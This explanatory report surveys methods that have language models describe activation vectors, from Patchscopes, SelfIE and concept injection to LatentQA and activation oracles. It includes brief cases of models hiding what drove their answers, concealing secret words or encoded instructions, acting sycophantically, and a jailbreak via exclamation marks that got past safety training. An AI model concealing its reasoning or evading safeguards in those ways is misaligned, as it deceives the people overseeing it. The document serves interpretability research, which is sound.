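# Can language models put the contents of their own activations into words?

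## What it means for a model to describe its own activations

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text, and chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on one. To make a prediction, the network turns its input into long lists of numbers called activations. Anyone with access to the network can print these numbers, but people can't tell what they mean by looking at them. Since about 2024, several research groups have tried giving an activation to a language model, often a copy of the one that produced it, and having that model describe in ordinary language what the numbers mean. This work belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks compute their outputs. Much of its appeal is practical, because an activation may contain information that the model's answers leave out.

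### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model given the unfinished sentence "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" first splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. We'll assume each of the eight words is one token. For each token, the model looks up a starting vector (a list of numbers) called an embedding. In Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta used in many of these experiments, each vector has 4,096 entries.

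The eight vectors then pass through a stack of layers, and each layer does two things. An attention step brings in information from other positions in the text. A second step, the multi-layer perceptron or MLP, transforms the vector at each position separately, and often supplies stored facts. Neither step overwrites what was there, because each adds its result to a running total. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write this as follows, leaving out a rescaling step:

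$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Here $h'_\ell$ stands for the total just after the attention step. The running total is called the residual stream, and the activation $h_{\ell,t}$ is its value after layer $\ell$ at token position $t$. At layer 0, the vector for "Dallas" is only the embedding of that word. Some layers later, it can also contain information from "capital" and "state", but not from "is", because these models process text from left to right. The final vector at "is" determines the next word, which should be "Austin".

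Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku answers a question like "What is the capital of the state where Dallas is located?" The researchers found internal activity for Dallas being in Texas, and then for Austin being the capital of Texas. When they swapped the Texas activity for California activity, the answer changed to Sacramento, which shows that the model relied on "Texas" even though the word appears in neither the question nor the answer.

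None of the 4,096 numbers stands for Texas on its own, however. The design of the residual stream doesn't assign meanings to individual entries, so a concept can lie along any direction, which is a particular weighted mixture of all the entries. Models also seem to represent more concepts than they have entries, a hypothesis known as superposition. If so, the directions must overlap, and each number contributes to many unrelated concepts. Barez and colleagues caution that superposition is still unproven for large models, and that numbers can have mixed meanings without it. Either way, a person reading the printout would have much the same difficulty interpreting individual numbers.

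Two existing tools for reading activations are often used as points of comparison. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read one chosen property from activations, such as whether a word is a noun. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) splits activations into many separate directions, which people or other models then label by inspecting the inputs that trigger them. Researchers don't have to choose properties in advance with an SAE, but they do have many directions to label. One SAE for Llama-3.1-8B has about 131,000 at every layer.

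### Handing the vector to a language model

The alternative is to treat the vector as if it were a word and ask a language model what it means. *Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) describes the general method. A researcher runs a model on some text and copies the activation at one layer and position. They then start a second run on a different prompt, such as "Tell me facts about X", and replace the vector at X with the copied one. The second run continues as usual, and the text it produces is the description. One demonstration used activations from the last token of "Alexander the Great" at successive layers. The 'descriptions' from the earliest layers were about Great Britain, the next were about the Great Depression, and only those from later layers were about Alexander.

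The target model is the model that produced the activation, and the verbalizer is the model that receives it and writes the text. (*Patchscopes* uses "target model" for the receiving model instead.) Later methods still insert the activation into the verbalizer but change other parts of the procedure. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) pass the vector in at the embedding layer as a "continuous token" and train the verbalizer on examples of correct descriptions. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) replace a placeholder token's embedding with the vector and train a second model to rebuild the activation from the verbalizer's text.

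The phrase "its own activations" is therefore slightly loose. The verbalizer is often a copy of the target, but training changes only the copy. Li, Guo and colleagues concede that this is not self-explanation in the strictest sense, but argue that the unaltered model is the one people want explained.

### Why asking in chat is a different procedure

When Anthropic's researchers asked Claude how it had added 36 and 59, it described the schoolbook method of carrying the one. But using tracing tools, they had found that one pathway estimated the sum while another worked out the last digit. The company suggests that the description didn't match because the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people wrote, but had to learn to do arithmetic without such guidance.

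A model's explanation of its answer comes from a new computation. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, describes it as a further pass through the network, conditioned on the answer already given, and nothing guarantees that this pass uses whatever produced the answer. In an experiment from the paper, each multiple-choice question came with a sentence saying that a domain expert had chosen a particular option, which was always wrong. This raised the rate of choosing that option by 64 to 68 percentage points in three small open models. When asked afterwards for their reasons, three of the four models in the study attributed the answer to the expert in at most 1.8% of cases, and the fourth did so in 6.4%. The explaining pass could still have used the cue without mentioning it, a possibility that Eftekharizadeh leaves open.

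The explanations a model gives in chat can help predict its behavior. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports an experiment in which other models predicted a model's behavior with and without its explanations. For the best-performing models, the explanations corrected roughly a third of the wrong predictions. But an explanation can improve predictions by giving a good general theory of the model, even if it doesn't describe any particular internal state.

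An experimenter using a verbalizer chooses which activation vector it describes. The vector comes from a known layer and position, and in the basic set-up the verbalizer isn't given the original text. If the prompt stays the same and the description changes when the vector changes, the vector caused the change, though sampling adds some randomness, so the experimenter would want to repeat the comparison. This ties the description to the model's activations much more closely than asking the model in chat does, but the description can still be false.

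### Privileged access

The term "privileged access" comes from the philosophy of mind. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (Comşa and Shanahan, 2025) notes that, on many orthodox accounts, people discern their own mental states directly, while everyone else has to go by outward signs. Other philosophers and psychologists give this advantage much less weight, even for humans. A language model has privileged access if it can describe its own states better than an observer who sees only its inputs and outputs, or better than another model given the same training.

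Someone can make a true report about themselves without introspecting. In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) imagine an experimenter who takes a sleeping person's temperature and shows them the thermometer when they wake. The person can now correctly report a fever, but so could anyone else in the room. Song and colleagues therefore require introspection to use a process that is more reliable than any process available to a third party that uses the same amount of computation or less. The limit on computation is needed for language models because an outsider who has the text and the model's weights (the numbers fixed in training) can recompute any activation exactly.

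The definition contains two comparisons that are easy to confuse. If a verbalizer does better than an observer who sees only the text, the activation supplied something useful, but perhaps any competent reader of activations could have extracted it. Showing that being the same model helps requires a second comparison, in which a different model receives the same activations and the same training and still does worse. Li, Guo and colleagues state their "privileged access hypothesis" in terms of this second comparison. The experimental evidence is mixed, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026).

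A clear win would also not settle whether models introspect in the usual sense. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue that privileged access is necessary for introspection but not sufficient. A language model uses its hidden states in every task, including judging whether a film review is positive, and nobody calls that introspection. They want evidence that the model also represents facts about those states. A rule that printed "my activations were altered" whenever a vector grew too long would be accurate without involving any self-knowledge.

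### What a description may be reporting

Suppose a verbalizer receives the target model's activation at "Dallas" and writes "a city in Texas". The words "a city" could simply reflect the input text, which the activation still carries. It is harder to tell where "Texas" came from. The target may have retrieved that fact by this layer, in which case the description reflects the target's own processing. Or the verbalizer may have recovered only the name Dallas from the activation and added Texas from its general knowledge.

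*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point with the example of a person called Alice. If the verbalizer names Alice's country of origin, it may have read the country from the target's activations, or it may have read only her name and supplied the country from its own stored facts. A verbalizer that is a copy of the target starts out with the same stored facts, so a correct answer does not show which model supplied it. Ghandeharioun and colleagues had acknowledged a version of this problem in 2024, noting that the computation after a vector is inserted can add information, so a good description may include information that the vector did not hold.

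In the Dallas example, the California experiment gives independent evidence that Claude 3.5 Haiku used Texas as an intermediate step. Without such evidence, the source of a description remains ambiguous. Researchers can learn something about the target model from the description that they couldn't learn from the text only if it comes from the model's own processing.

Some descriptions are also wrong. Given a couplet about a hungry rabbit, one of Anthropic's verbalizers produced a description that quoted the words "Wearing my white jacket", which were not in the passage. Researchers call a fluent claim a confabulation if it is false or if the activation does not support it. False claims about the input are easy to catch by checking the input. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a plain-language account of the method, warns that claims about the model's internal reasoning could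 be wrong in the same way, and there is no transcript of that reasoning to check them against.

### Unspoken, unnamed and untranslatable

Unspoken content is something a model represents but does not say, though humans have words for it. For example, Anthropic studied a couplet whose first line is "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and found that Claude 3.5 Haiku already represented "rabbit" as a rhyme before it began the second line. When the researchers suppressed that representation, the model wrote a different line ending in "habit".

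An unnamed concept is a distinction that humans could grasp but have no word for yet. The nearest everyday comparison comes from colour words. Russian speakers must choose between *goluboy* for lighter blue and *siniy* for darker blue, while English speakers can call both "blue". In *Xeno-Interpretability*, Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) use this case to show that having a word for something is separate from having a representation of it. An English speaker could learn the distinction from a few paint samples. The comparison is imperfect because Russian has words for the two blues, whereas an unnamed concept in a model would not yet have a word in any language.

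An untranslatable concept is a distinction that a model uses but that no description would convey to a human. Pierucci and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which researchers can locate an internal structure, measure its activity, and change the model's behaviour by manipulating it, but nobody can state what it distinguishes. They say that whether trained models contain such structures is an empirical question. It is hard to settle because failing to find a description is weak evidence that none exists.

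A verbalizer's success at describing unspoken content is very little evidence that it can describe unnamed or untranslatable concepts. Experimenters normally need to know the right answer before they can score a description, so they test content that people can already put into words, such as Texas or a rhyme. A verbalizer could get a perfect score on every such test by matching vectors to existing vocabulary. Given a vector for *goluboy*, the Russian word for light blue, a verbalizer that knew no Russian might match it to "blue", which is true but omits the lightness that sets *goluboy* apart from other blues. Given a vector for an untranslatable concept, it would presumably still write a fluent paragraph, and a reader couldn't detect the failure from the paragraph alone.

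Two questions remain, and evidence on one does not necessarily apply to the other. The first is whether a model has access to its own states that an outside observer lacks. The second is whether that access could let it name a concept no human holds, or whether putting its states into words produces only familiar ideas.

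## Placing an activation in a prompt without further training

The approach began with ordinary language models that had not been trained to read activations. Two groups published versions of it in early 2024. A language model can repeat, summarize or describe whatever comes earlier in its prompt, so both groups tried putting a vector there instead of a word.

### Patchscopes

Suppose a researcher wants to know what Vicuna 13B, an open chat model, has made of the phrase "Diana, Princess of Wales" by a certain layer. With Patchscopes, they run the model on the phrase, called the source prompt $S$, and save the activation at its last token, "Wales". They then copy it over a placeholder, such as the letter x, in a second prompt $T$ and let the model continue from there. Ghandeharioun and colleagues write the replacement as

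$$\bar{h}_{i^*}^{\ell^*} \leftarrow f(h_i^{\ell})$$

Here $h_i^{\ell}$ is the saved activation from layer $\ell$ and position $i$, and $\bar{h}_{i^*}^{\ell^*}$ is the activation it replaces in the second run. The function $f$ is usually the identity, so the vector goes in unchanged. If the receiving model $M^*$ differs from the original model $M$, researchers fit $f$ on pairs of activations from the two models, because different models represent the same concepts with different directions.

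The wording of $T$ determines what kind of answer the model gives. The simplest choice is the token-identity prompt, which repeats arbitrary tokens. Barez and colleagues give the example "cat → cat; 135 → 135; hello → hello; ?", where the vector replaces the question mark. The examples set up a pattern of repetition, so the model should write the word that the vector stands for. Ghandeharioun and colleagues used this prompt to guess, from a middle layer, which word the original model would predict. From layer 10 onward, it did better than the logit lens, an older tool that skips the remaining layers and converts the vector straight into word probabilities.

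To get a description of Diana, the researchers used a prompt that gave short descriptions of three other subjects ("Syria: Country in the Middle East, Leonardo DiCaprio: American actor", and one for Samsung) and ended in x. They inserted each vector at the same layer it came from.

| Layer | What Vicuna 13B wrote |
|---|---|
| 1–2 | Country in the United Kingdom |
| 3 | Country in Europe |
| 4 | Title held by female sovereigns in their own right or by queens consort |
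| 5 | Title given to the wife of the Prince of Wales (and later King) |
| 6 | Diana, Princess of Wales (1961-1997), the first wife of Prince Charles |

At first, the activation at "Wales" represents little more than the word itself. Attention then adds "Princess of", and by layer 6 it has also added "Diana". A researcher using a probe would have had to guess in advance that "a royal title" was worth testing for.

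The full description at layer 6 also mentions Diana's beauty and humanitarian work. As with "Texas" in the Dallas example, Vicuna may have added those details from its own knowledge during the second run.

The same problem affects the scores. Ghandeharioun and colleagues took activations for company names from GPT-J, an older open model. Their method produced the chief executive's name 47.8% of the time, compared with 5.0% for a trained probe. But they counted a success if the right name appeared within 20 tokens for at least one insertion layer, while the probe had a single guess and often very little training data. GPT-J could also have recognized the company from the vector and recalled its chief executive during the second run.

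### The insertion layer and the length of the vector

The results vary a good deal with the layer at which the vector is inserted. For "Paris Hilton", whose last token is "ton", Vicuna described a type of pasta (presumably rigatoni) at layer 1, the hotel chain at layers 2 to 4, and the socialite at layers 5 and 6. At layer 7 the description was "Placeholder for a variable or concept", and by layer 10 it was "x is a placeholder".

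Vicuna still had information about Paris Hilton. A vector inserted at layer 7 replaces the placeholder x only from that layer onward, so the original activations for x remain in layers 1 to 6, and each new token of the description can attend to them. Ghandeharioun and colleagues call this placeholder contamination. Because of it, a bad description from a late layer may be due more to the insertion than to what the activation contains.

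The vector's length also matters. In most current models, each layer rescales its input to a standard length before processing it, so it computes almost the same result for a long vector and a short one pointing the same way. The layer then adds that result to the unscaled vector in the residual stream, which can swamp a short vector but barely changes a very long one. Vectors tend to get longer in later layers. *Did I See It or Think It?* (Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) found that vectors representing concepts grew about twentyfold between layers 21 and 41 of Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google. If a researcher copies a late vector into an early layer without rescaling it, the vector may therefore pass through several layers almost unchanged.

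### SelfIE

Chen, Vondrick and Mao (2024), in *SelfIE*, inserted every vector at layer 3, whichever layer it came from. They reasoned that all layers add to the same running total and so probably represent information in the same way. Inserting the vector early also leaves fewer layers in which the placeholder's own activations survive. Most of their experiments used Meta's LLaMA-2-70B-Chat. They put five copies of a placeholder in the user's message, replaced all five with the vector, and started the model's reply with "Sure, I'll summarize your message:". The model then had to summarize a message whose only content was the vector. Patchscopes prompts mostly demonstrate the task with a pattern or an unfinished phrase, whereas SelfIE prompts present it as a user's request.

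SelfIE also comes with a way to find the words that the model added by itself. If the description reads "Mount Everest is a popular tourist attraction", the vector may have contained only "Mount Everest", with the rest following from those two words. Chen and colleagues calculate a relevancy score for each word $t_i$:

$$P(t_i \mid I, t_{<i}, h) - P(t_i \mid I, t_{<i})$$

Here $I$ is the prompt, $t_{<i}$ is the description so far, and $h$ is the inserted vector. The second probability comes from a run without the vector. Once the description includes "Mount Everest", "tourist attraction" is about as likely with the vector as without it, so its score is close to zero. A high score shows only that the vector made the model more likely to write a word. A confabulation could also score well, so the score doesn't show that the word is true of the original model's processing.

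To check accuracy, Chen and colleagues used descriptions of small game worlds containing objects such as a chest that might be open or closed. They took the activation at the last mention of an object and asked the model to choose between the object's true state and a false one. The model chose correctly 60% to 80% of the time, did better with activations from later layers, and roughly matched a probe trained on 100 examples. Guessing would have been right about half the time, so this is modest evidence of accuracy.

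Other examples in the paper are harder to assess. In one, a run of exclamation marks helped a user get past a model's safety training, and the SelfIE descriptions mentioned urgency. Urgency could be why the trick worked, but most people would also guess that from looking at the prompt.

The verbalizers in the rest of this report developed from these two methods. According to Barez and colleagues, the methods' main weakness is that an ordinary language model hasn't been trained to read a vector from another run in place of a word. Inserting one can push the model into states unlike those in training, and information may be lost or distorted. Later methods train the verbalizer to read inserted activations and answer specific questions about them, using many vectors paired with correct answers.

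### Injecting a concept and asking about it

Patchscopes and SelfIE get a model to describe a vector without indicating to it that the vector is an activation. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2025), a researcher at Anthropic, asked models about their activations directly. In Lindsey's method, concept injection, the experimenter takes a vector whose meaning they already know, adds it to the model's activations, and asks the model whether it notices anything.

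One way to make such a vector is to contrast two texts. Lindsey recorded Claude Opus 4.1's activations on a message in capital letters and subtracted its activations on a control message. When Lindsey injected the difference, the model reported an injected thought related to loudness or shouting. For the main experiment, Lindsey used 50 ordinary words, including "bread", "sadness" and "volcanoes":

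$$v_c = a_c - \bar{a}, \qquad h' = h + \alpha v_c$$

The activation $a_c$ comes from the last token before the model's reply to "Tell me about bread", and $\bar{a}$ is the average over 100 other words. Subtracting the average removes what such requests have in common. The number $\alpha$ sets the strength of the injection. The experimenter adds the vector to the existing activation, whereas Patchscopes replaces the activation.

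The model is told in the prompt that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into its mind and will do so on half of the trials. It is then asked, "Do you detect an injected thought? If so, what is the injected thought about?" A trial counted as a success only if the model named the thought correctly and reported detecting it before or while naming it. If the report could come later, the vector might have made the model write "bread", and the model could then have inferred the injection from its own output.

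Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best injection strength and the best layer, which was roughly two thirds of the way through the network. With no injection, none of the released Claude models reported an injected thought in 100 trials. If the injection was too strong, the answers became incoherent. The same vectors didn't make the model more likely to say yes to unrelated questions such as whether humans can breathe underwater.

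In another experiment, Lindsey wrote an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's side of a conversation and asked the model whether it had meant to say that. Models normally answered that it was an accident. When Lindsey injected the "bread" vector into activations before the word appeared, Opus 4.1 more often accepted the word as intended and sometimes gave a false reason for it. Injecting the vector after the word didn't have this effect. This suggests that the model uses its earlier activations when judging whether an output was its own.

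### Noticing and naming

In concept injection, the text is identical whether or not the experimenter injects anything, so a correct "yes" has to depend on the activations. Singh and colleagues accept this, but argue that the model may only be detecting that something is unusual. They added trials with no injection in which the prompt told the model it was obsessed with some topic. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B often classified these as injections. When the researchers offered "manipulation through the text" as a separate answer, Llama-3.1-70B did about as well as chance, and Qwen-3-32B mostly chose "no intervention".

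Naming the injected concept is more relevant to verbalization than noticing the injection, and it is also less reliable. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) tested 821 concepts on two of the largest open models. At its best layer for noticing, Qwen3-235B reported an injection in 53.9% of its coherent answers, but its rate of correct naming was at most 13.9% at any layer. Of its 4,733 wrong guesses, 74.8% were "apple". Llama 3.1 405B also guessed "apple" more than any other wrong word. The wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete and pleasant words, with no apparent relation to the injected concept.

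Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect an anomaly without detecting its content, and that they name the content correctly because the injected vector pushes them toward the word. They found that correct naming dropped sharply if they stopped the injection before the model began its answer. As a control, they also asked about experiences the model could not have, and at one setting Qwen said 29% of the time that it detected a feeling of having hands. It reported injected thoughts more often than that, but some of its yes answers probably come from a tendency to agree with strange questions.

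Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues found a result that this account of naming doesn't easily explain. They tested six models that accept both images and text, and only Gemma-3-27B did well. It gave the exact name of the injected concept in 31.3% of trials when asked about injected thoughts, but in only 3.3% when asked for the first word that came to mind under the same injection. If the injection simply pushed the model toward the word, it should have helped in both cases. However, the two questions may elicit different kinds of words, and none of the other four models for which this comparison was possible showed the same advantage.

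Even Gemma succeeded only with the right settings. In a sweep over layers, it never succeeded at layer 21 and did best at layer 37 of 62. When shown a blank gray image, it reported the injected concept as an object in the image in 22.7% of trials at the usual strength and 51% at double that strength. With a real object in the image, the rate at which it correctly noticed and named the injected concept fell from 34.7% to 2.7%.

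Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, looked for the parts of Gemma-3-27B responsible for noticing an injected vector. They used a tool similar to an SAE to split the MLP computations into separate features. Some features, which they call gates, push the model toward answering "No" by default. An injected vector activates many weak "evidence carriers" in the layers just after the injection, and these suppress the gates, so the model can answer "Yes". When the researchers reset the strongest gates to their normal level during an injection, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. They tested naming by starting the model's answer with "Yes, I detect an injected thought", and the same reset lowered it only from 57.7% to 46.2%. Noticing and naming therefore seem to depend on largely different mechanisms.

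Whether a model can detect an injection also depends on its training before release. The version of Gemma without chat training was about as likely to report a thought without an injection as with one. In OLMo-3.1-32B, an open model with published checkpoints from each stage of training, the ability to detect injections first appeared after training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Chat training also seems to suppress this ability. When Macar and colleagues removed the direction associated with refusing requests from Gemma's activations, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%.

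They also summarize *Latent Introspection*, in which Pearson-Vogel and colleagues (2026) injected a concept only into an earlier part of the conversation and then asked the model about it. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model detected 0.3% of these injections by default, but 39.9% when the prompt included accurate information about how introspection in such models might work. Claude's one-in-five rate probably depends on the prompt and the training as much as on any fixed limit.

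### Vectors that match no word

The concepts in these main experiments started as human words. Lindsey made the bread vector by asking about bread, so the best possible answer was "bread". A perfect score would have shown only that the model can recover known words. The capital-letters vector is a slightly harder case because it came from a style of writing, but people already associate capitals with shouting.

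Random vectors show what a model does when there is no word to recover. Opus 4.1 noticed them in only 9 of 100 trials, and Lindsey had to make them as long as a concept vector at strength 8, four times the strength used in the main experiment. The words Opus 4.1 gave for random vectors, and for concept vectors with their signs reversed, included "mirror", "water" and "Pennsylvania", with no visible pattern. Lindsey suspects the model confabulated them. Gemma reported none of the 150 random directions that Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues tried.

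Patchscopes can produce an ordinary-sounding description from a half-processed vector. For "Will Smith" at layer 2, Vicuna completed the name as "Smithsonas" and described it as an American rock band. Ghandeharioun and colleagues took this to be a blend of two band names. A reader who didn't know the source prompt would have had little reason to doubt the description.

These failures leave open whether an untrained model could describe an unnamed concept. A random direction probably corresponds to no distinction the model makes, so there may be nothing to describe. A better test would use a direction that the model uses but that nobody derived from a word.

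Macar and colleagues came fairly close to this. They took the vectors of concepts that Gemma often detected, removed the main direction separating them from the concepts it missed, and looked for the largest remaining patterns of variation. Gemma detected injections along each of the three directions they extracted. One direction separated casual from formal language, a familiar distinction, and the researchers identified it partly by checking which words it promoted. The experiment measured whether Gemma detected the injections, not whether it could describe the directions.

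They also measured 419 concepts with one-token names, with a less encouraging result. Vectors that pushed Gemma's output more strongly toward the concept's name tended to lie further in the direction typical of concepts it noticed, with a rank correlation of about 0.6. The correlation may have some other cause, since Macar and colleagues ruled out alignment with the output vocabulary as an explanation for noticing. But a model without further training may be less likely to notice a concept that has no name, because there is no word for its vector to push toward.

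## Training a model to answer questions about activations

To train a verbalizer, researchers need many activations and a correct description of each. Nobody can read an activation, so the descriptions have to come from another source. In *LatentQA*, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) gave the target model an instruction, saved its activations from a later part of the conversation, and trained a copy of the model to answer questions about the instruction from those activations. They knew the correct answers because they had chosen the instruction. The name is short for latent question answering, and "latents" is another word for activations.

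### One training example

Each example begins with a short conversation. In one, the instruction is "In your next reply, please try to evoke a brief sense of triumphant hubris." A user then says they want to set ambitious goals but feel hesitant, and the assistant boasts about how easily it beat its own last goal. OpenAI's o1-preview wrote the instruction and the conversation, then wrote questions and answers about them. One question is how the model will express itself when asked about past difficulties. The correct answer is that it should recount them "with a flair of superiority and ease".

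The target model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, reads the instruction and the user's message, and the researchers save its activations at layer 15, about halfway through the network. They discard the activations from the instruction because those still carry the embeddings of the words "triumphant hubris", so the verbalizer could find the answer there without learning to read anything deeper. The user's message doesn't mention hubris, so the verbalizer has to use the information that attention has moved from the instruction into the activations at the message's tokens.

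The verbalizer starts as a copy of Llama. Its prompt is a row of question marks, one for each saved vector, followed by the question. The saved vectors replace the activations at the question marks in the first layer, and the verbalizer assigns a probability to each token of the correct answer. Training minimizes the cross-entropy loss, which for one example is

$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\sum_{t} \log p_\phi(a_t \mid H, q, a_{<t})$$

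Here $H$ is the set of saved activations, $q$ is the question, $a_t$ is the $t$-th token of the answer, and $\phi$ stands for the verbalizer's weights. A token to which the verbalizer assigned 50% probability adds about 0.7 to the loss, and one to which it assigned 1% adds about 4.6. The loss is lowest when the verbalizer assigns 100% probability to each token of the sentence that o1-preview wrote.

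The dataset has 16,732 examples covering facts stated in the context, goals and personas. Some use activations from the instruction, and others include the assistant's reply. Pan and colleagues also tried other pairs of layers. Reading from layer 15 and writing to the first layer gave the lowest error on new questions, even though vectors from those two layers look quite different. A trained verbalizer can learn to handle the mismatch, and inserting the vector at the first layer leaves the most layers to process it.

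### What the first verbalizer could read

In the main test, Llama had a hidden instruction to pretend to be a famous person or character. The verbalizer received only the activations from the user's messages and answered questions such as what the assistant's most famous discovery was. GPT-4 then used those answers to pick a name from a list of 25. This identified the persona 100% of the time with a mixed list and 92% of the time with a list of only scientists. None of the personas had appeared in the verbalizer's training. When GPT-4 read the whole conversation instead, it scored 2.7 points lower on the mixed list and 18.7 points lower on the scientists. Every method got another conversation to work from after a wrong guess, so all of these scores are somewhat inflated.

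One of the scientists was Claude Shannon. Llama's replies hinted at codebreaking, which fits Alan Turing just as well. Only the activations distinguished the two, because the context included an instruction naming Shannon. The verbalizer recovered a part of the input that GPT-4 couldn't see, which is useful but not the same as reporting how Llama reasoned.

In the other reading test, the verbalizer received activations for a country and named its currency 86.9% of the time, compared with 24.3% for Patchscopes and 17.7% for a probe. As with "Texas" in the Dallas example, the verbalizer may have supplied the currency from its own knowledge.

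Pan and colleagues acknowledge that the verbalizer may hallucinate, because there is no ground truth for activations. They offer some evidence for its descriptions by running the method in reverse. They adjusted Llama's weights until the verbalizer described its activations as those of a model that loves the Golden Gate Bridge. Llama then worked the bridge into its answers, including one about the color of the sky. The verbalizer must therefore respond to directions in the activations that affect Llama's behavior, at least for traits that someone can specify in words.

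*Doc2LoRA Provides Decodable Representations of Scientific Ideas* (2026) reports that an attempt to reproduce LatentQA from the released code and checkpoint failed. The training data seem sound, since another group used them to train verbalizers that worked.

### Activation oracles

That group wanted a verbalizer that could answer any question about any activation, including questions unlike those in its training. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, kept the basic design and changed the injection and the training data. An oracle's prompt gives the layer, then one placeholder for each vector, then a question:

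> Layer 18: ? ? ? Is this a positive sentiment?

After the oracle's second layer, each target vector $v_i$ changes the activation $h_i$ at its placeholder as follows:

$$h'_i = h_i + \lVert h_i \rVert \frac{v_i}{\lVert v_i \rVert}$$

The fraction keeps the direction of $v_i$ and discards its length. Multiplying by $\lVert h_i \rVert$ then makes the added vector as long as the activation already there, so researchers don't have to choose a separate scale for vectors from each layer. Karvonen and colleagues add the vector because replacing the old activation, as Pan and colleagues did, caused trouble during training. When they tried replacement at the second layer, activations at the placeholders grew about 100,000 times longer.

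The training mix has about a million examples of three kinds.

| Task | Examples | What the oracle must do | Where the correct answer comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context prediction | 600,000 | Write the tokens just before or after the activations | The document itself |
| Classification | 336,000 | Answer yes or no, e.g. "Is this a negative review?" | Labels in existing datasets |
| Instruction questions | 64,000 | Answer questions such as "What is the assistant's tone?" | o1-preview's answers from LatentQA |

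Context prediction examples need no labelling, so researchers can make as many as their supply of text allows. Training on them also seems to teach something general. Karvonen and colleagues trained one oracle on 400,000 examples of the other two tasks, and another on 400,000 examples of which 60% were context prediction. The second oracle did better on most tests, although it had seen far fewer examples of the other two tasks.

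### Knowledge that the text does not contain

The most interesting tests used target models that had learned something in fine-tuning, which is additional training on a narrow task. The oracle had learned to read only the original model's activations, and the prompts didn't contain what the target models had learned.

In the Taboo test, each of 20 copies of Gemma-2-9B was trained to give hints about a secret word, such as "moon", without ever saying it. After the model refused a demand for the word, the oracle received the model's activations and the question "What is the secret word in this text?" It answered correctly 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier tool that uses the model's internals. In a second test, Llama-3.3-70B was trained to follow an encoded instruction without revealing it. The oracle recovered the instruction in 59% of cases, compared with 52% for the best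 such tool. In a third test, a model was trained to treat the user as male or female and to deny knowing which. The oracle had only these two answers to choose from and was right 97% of the time.

These tests help determine where an answer comes from, because an oracle that has never encountered the secret word in connection with the target can't recall it. In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) tested four oracles with a list of 20 possible secret words. They explain that without activations, an oracle's input would be the same whichever word was secret, so it could be right at most one time in twenty. All four oracles did better than that.

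PersonaQA applies the same idea to facts about people. Karvonen and colleagues trained models on biographies of 100 invented people, shuffling the details so that they couldn't be guessed from a name. For example, Maria Silva might like pizza and the board game mancala. The target was then given only "My name is Maria Silva", and the oracle had to name her favorite food. Oracles for the open models were right about 14% of the time, up from about 5% without oracle training. The oracle for Claude 3.5 Haiku reached 35%, but more training data made little difference to its score.

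The low scores don't necessarily mean that the oracles read activations badly. The fine-tuned models could answer over 80% of open questions about these people, but did little better than chance on yes-or-no questions about the same facts. A model that has read only a person's name may not yet have retrieved that person's favorite food, in which case no verbalizer could find it.

The better results may also overstate how well the method would work in practice. Karvonen and colleagues wrote two questions by hand for each secret-keeping test and reported the one that did better on a separate set of prompts, a choice that an auditor who didn't know the answers couldn't make. Narrow fine-tuning can also leave an unusually strong trace in a model's activations. For Taboo, the researchers tried to weaken this trace by making 90% of the training data ordinary chat, but these models still differ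 from the original in one deliberate way, compared with thousands for a commercial chatbot and its base model.

### The wording of the question

An oracle's answer depends on both the activation and the question. In *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) tested the published oracles on Qwen3 models that were reasoning through problems in mathematics, physics and logic. Almost half of the answers were too generic to check, such as "The model is uncertain about its calculations." The specific answers were often wrong. For example, when the researchers asked an oracle whether a model working on a puzzle about ice cubes in a frying pan was missing any information, it answered that the model was missing the number of fish caught on the first day.

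In this answer, the idea of missing information comes from the question, and the details are made up. To measure how often that happens, Jakkli and colleagues collected 54 short passages of reasoning from problems with all the necessary facts. The oracle reported missing information in 59% of them. They then took versions of the problems that did lack a fact, gave them to the target, and inserted the same 54 passages into its reasoning. Only the problems had changed, so an oracle that could detect the difference should have changed its answers. It gave the same verdict in 53 of the 54 cases.

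The oracle failed in a similar way on arithmetic. It had to predict the target's answer before the target wrote it, and it output "the number 10" for problems whose answers ranged from −8369 to 2408.

Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, asked an oracle a yes-or-no question about whether the target was being sycophantic, meaning that it was giving the answer the user wanted. The oracle's accuracy was 50%, no better than chance, because Qwen-based oracles tend to answer "No" to everything. But when one sycophantic case and one honest case were picked at random, the oracle gave "Yes" a higher probability in the sycophantic case 83% of the time. This measure, known as AUC, also changed much less than accuracy when the researchers reworded the question.

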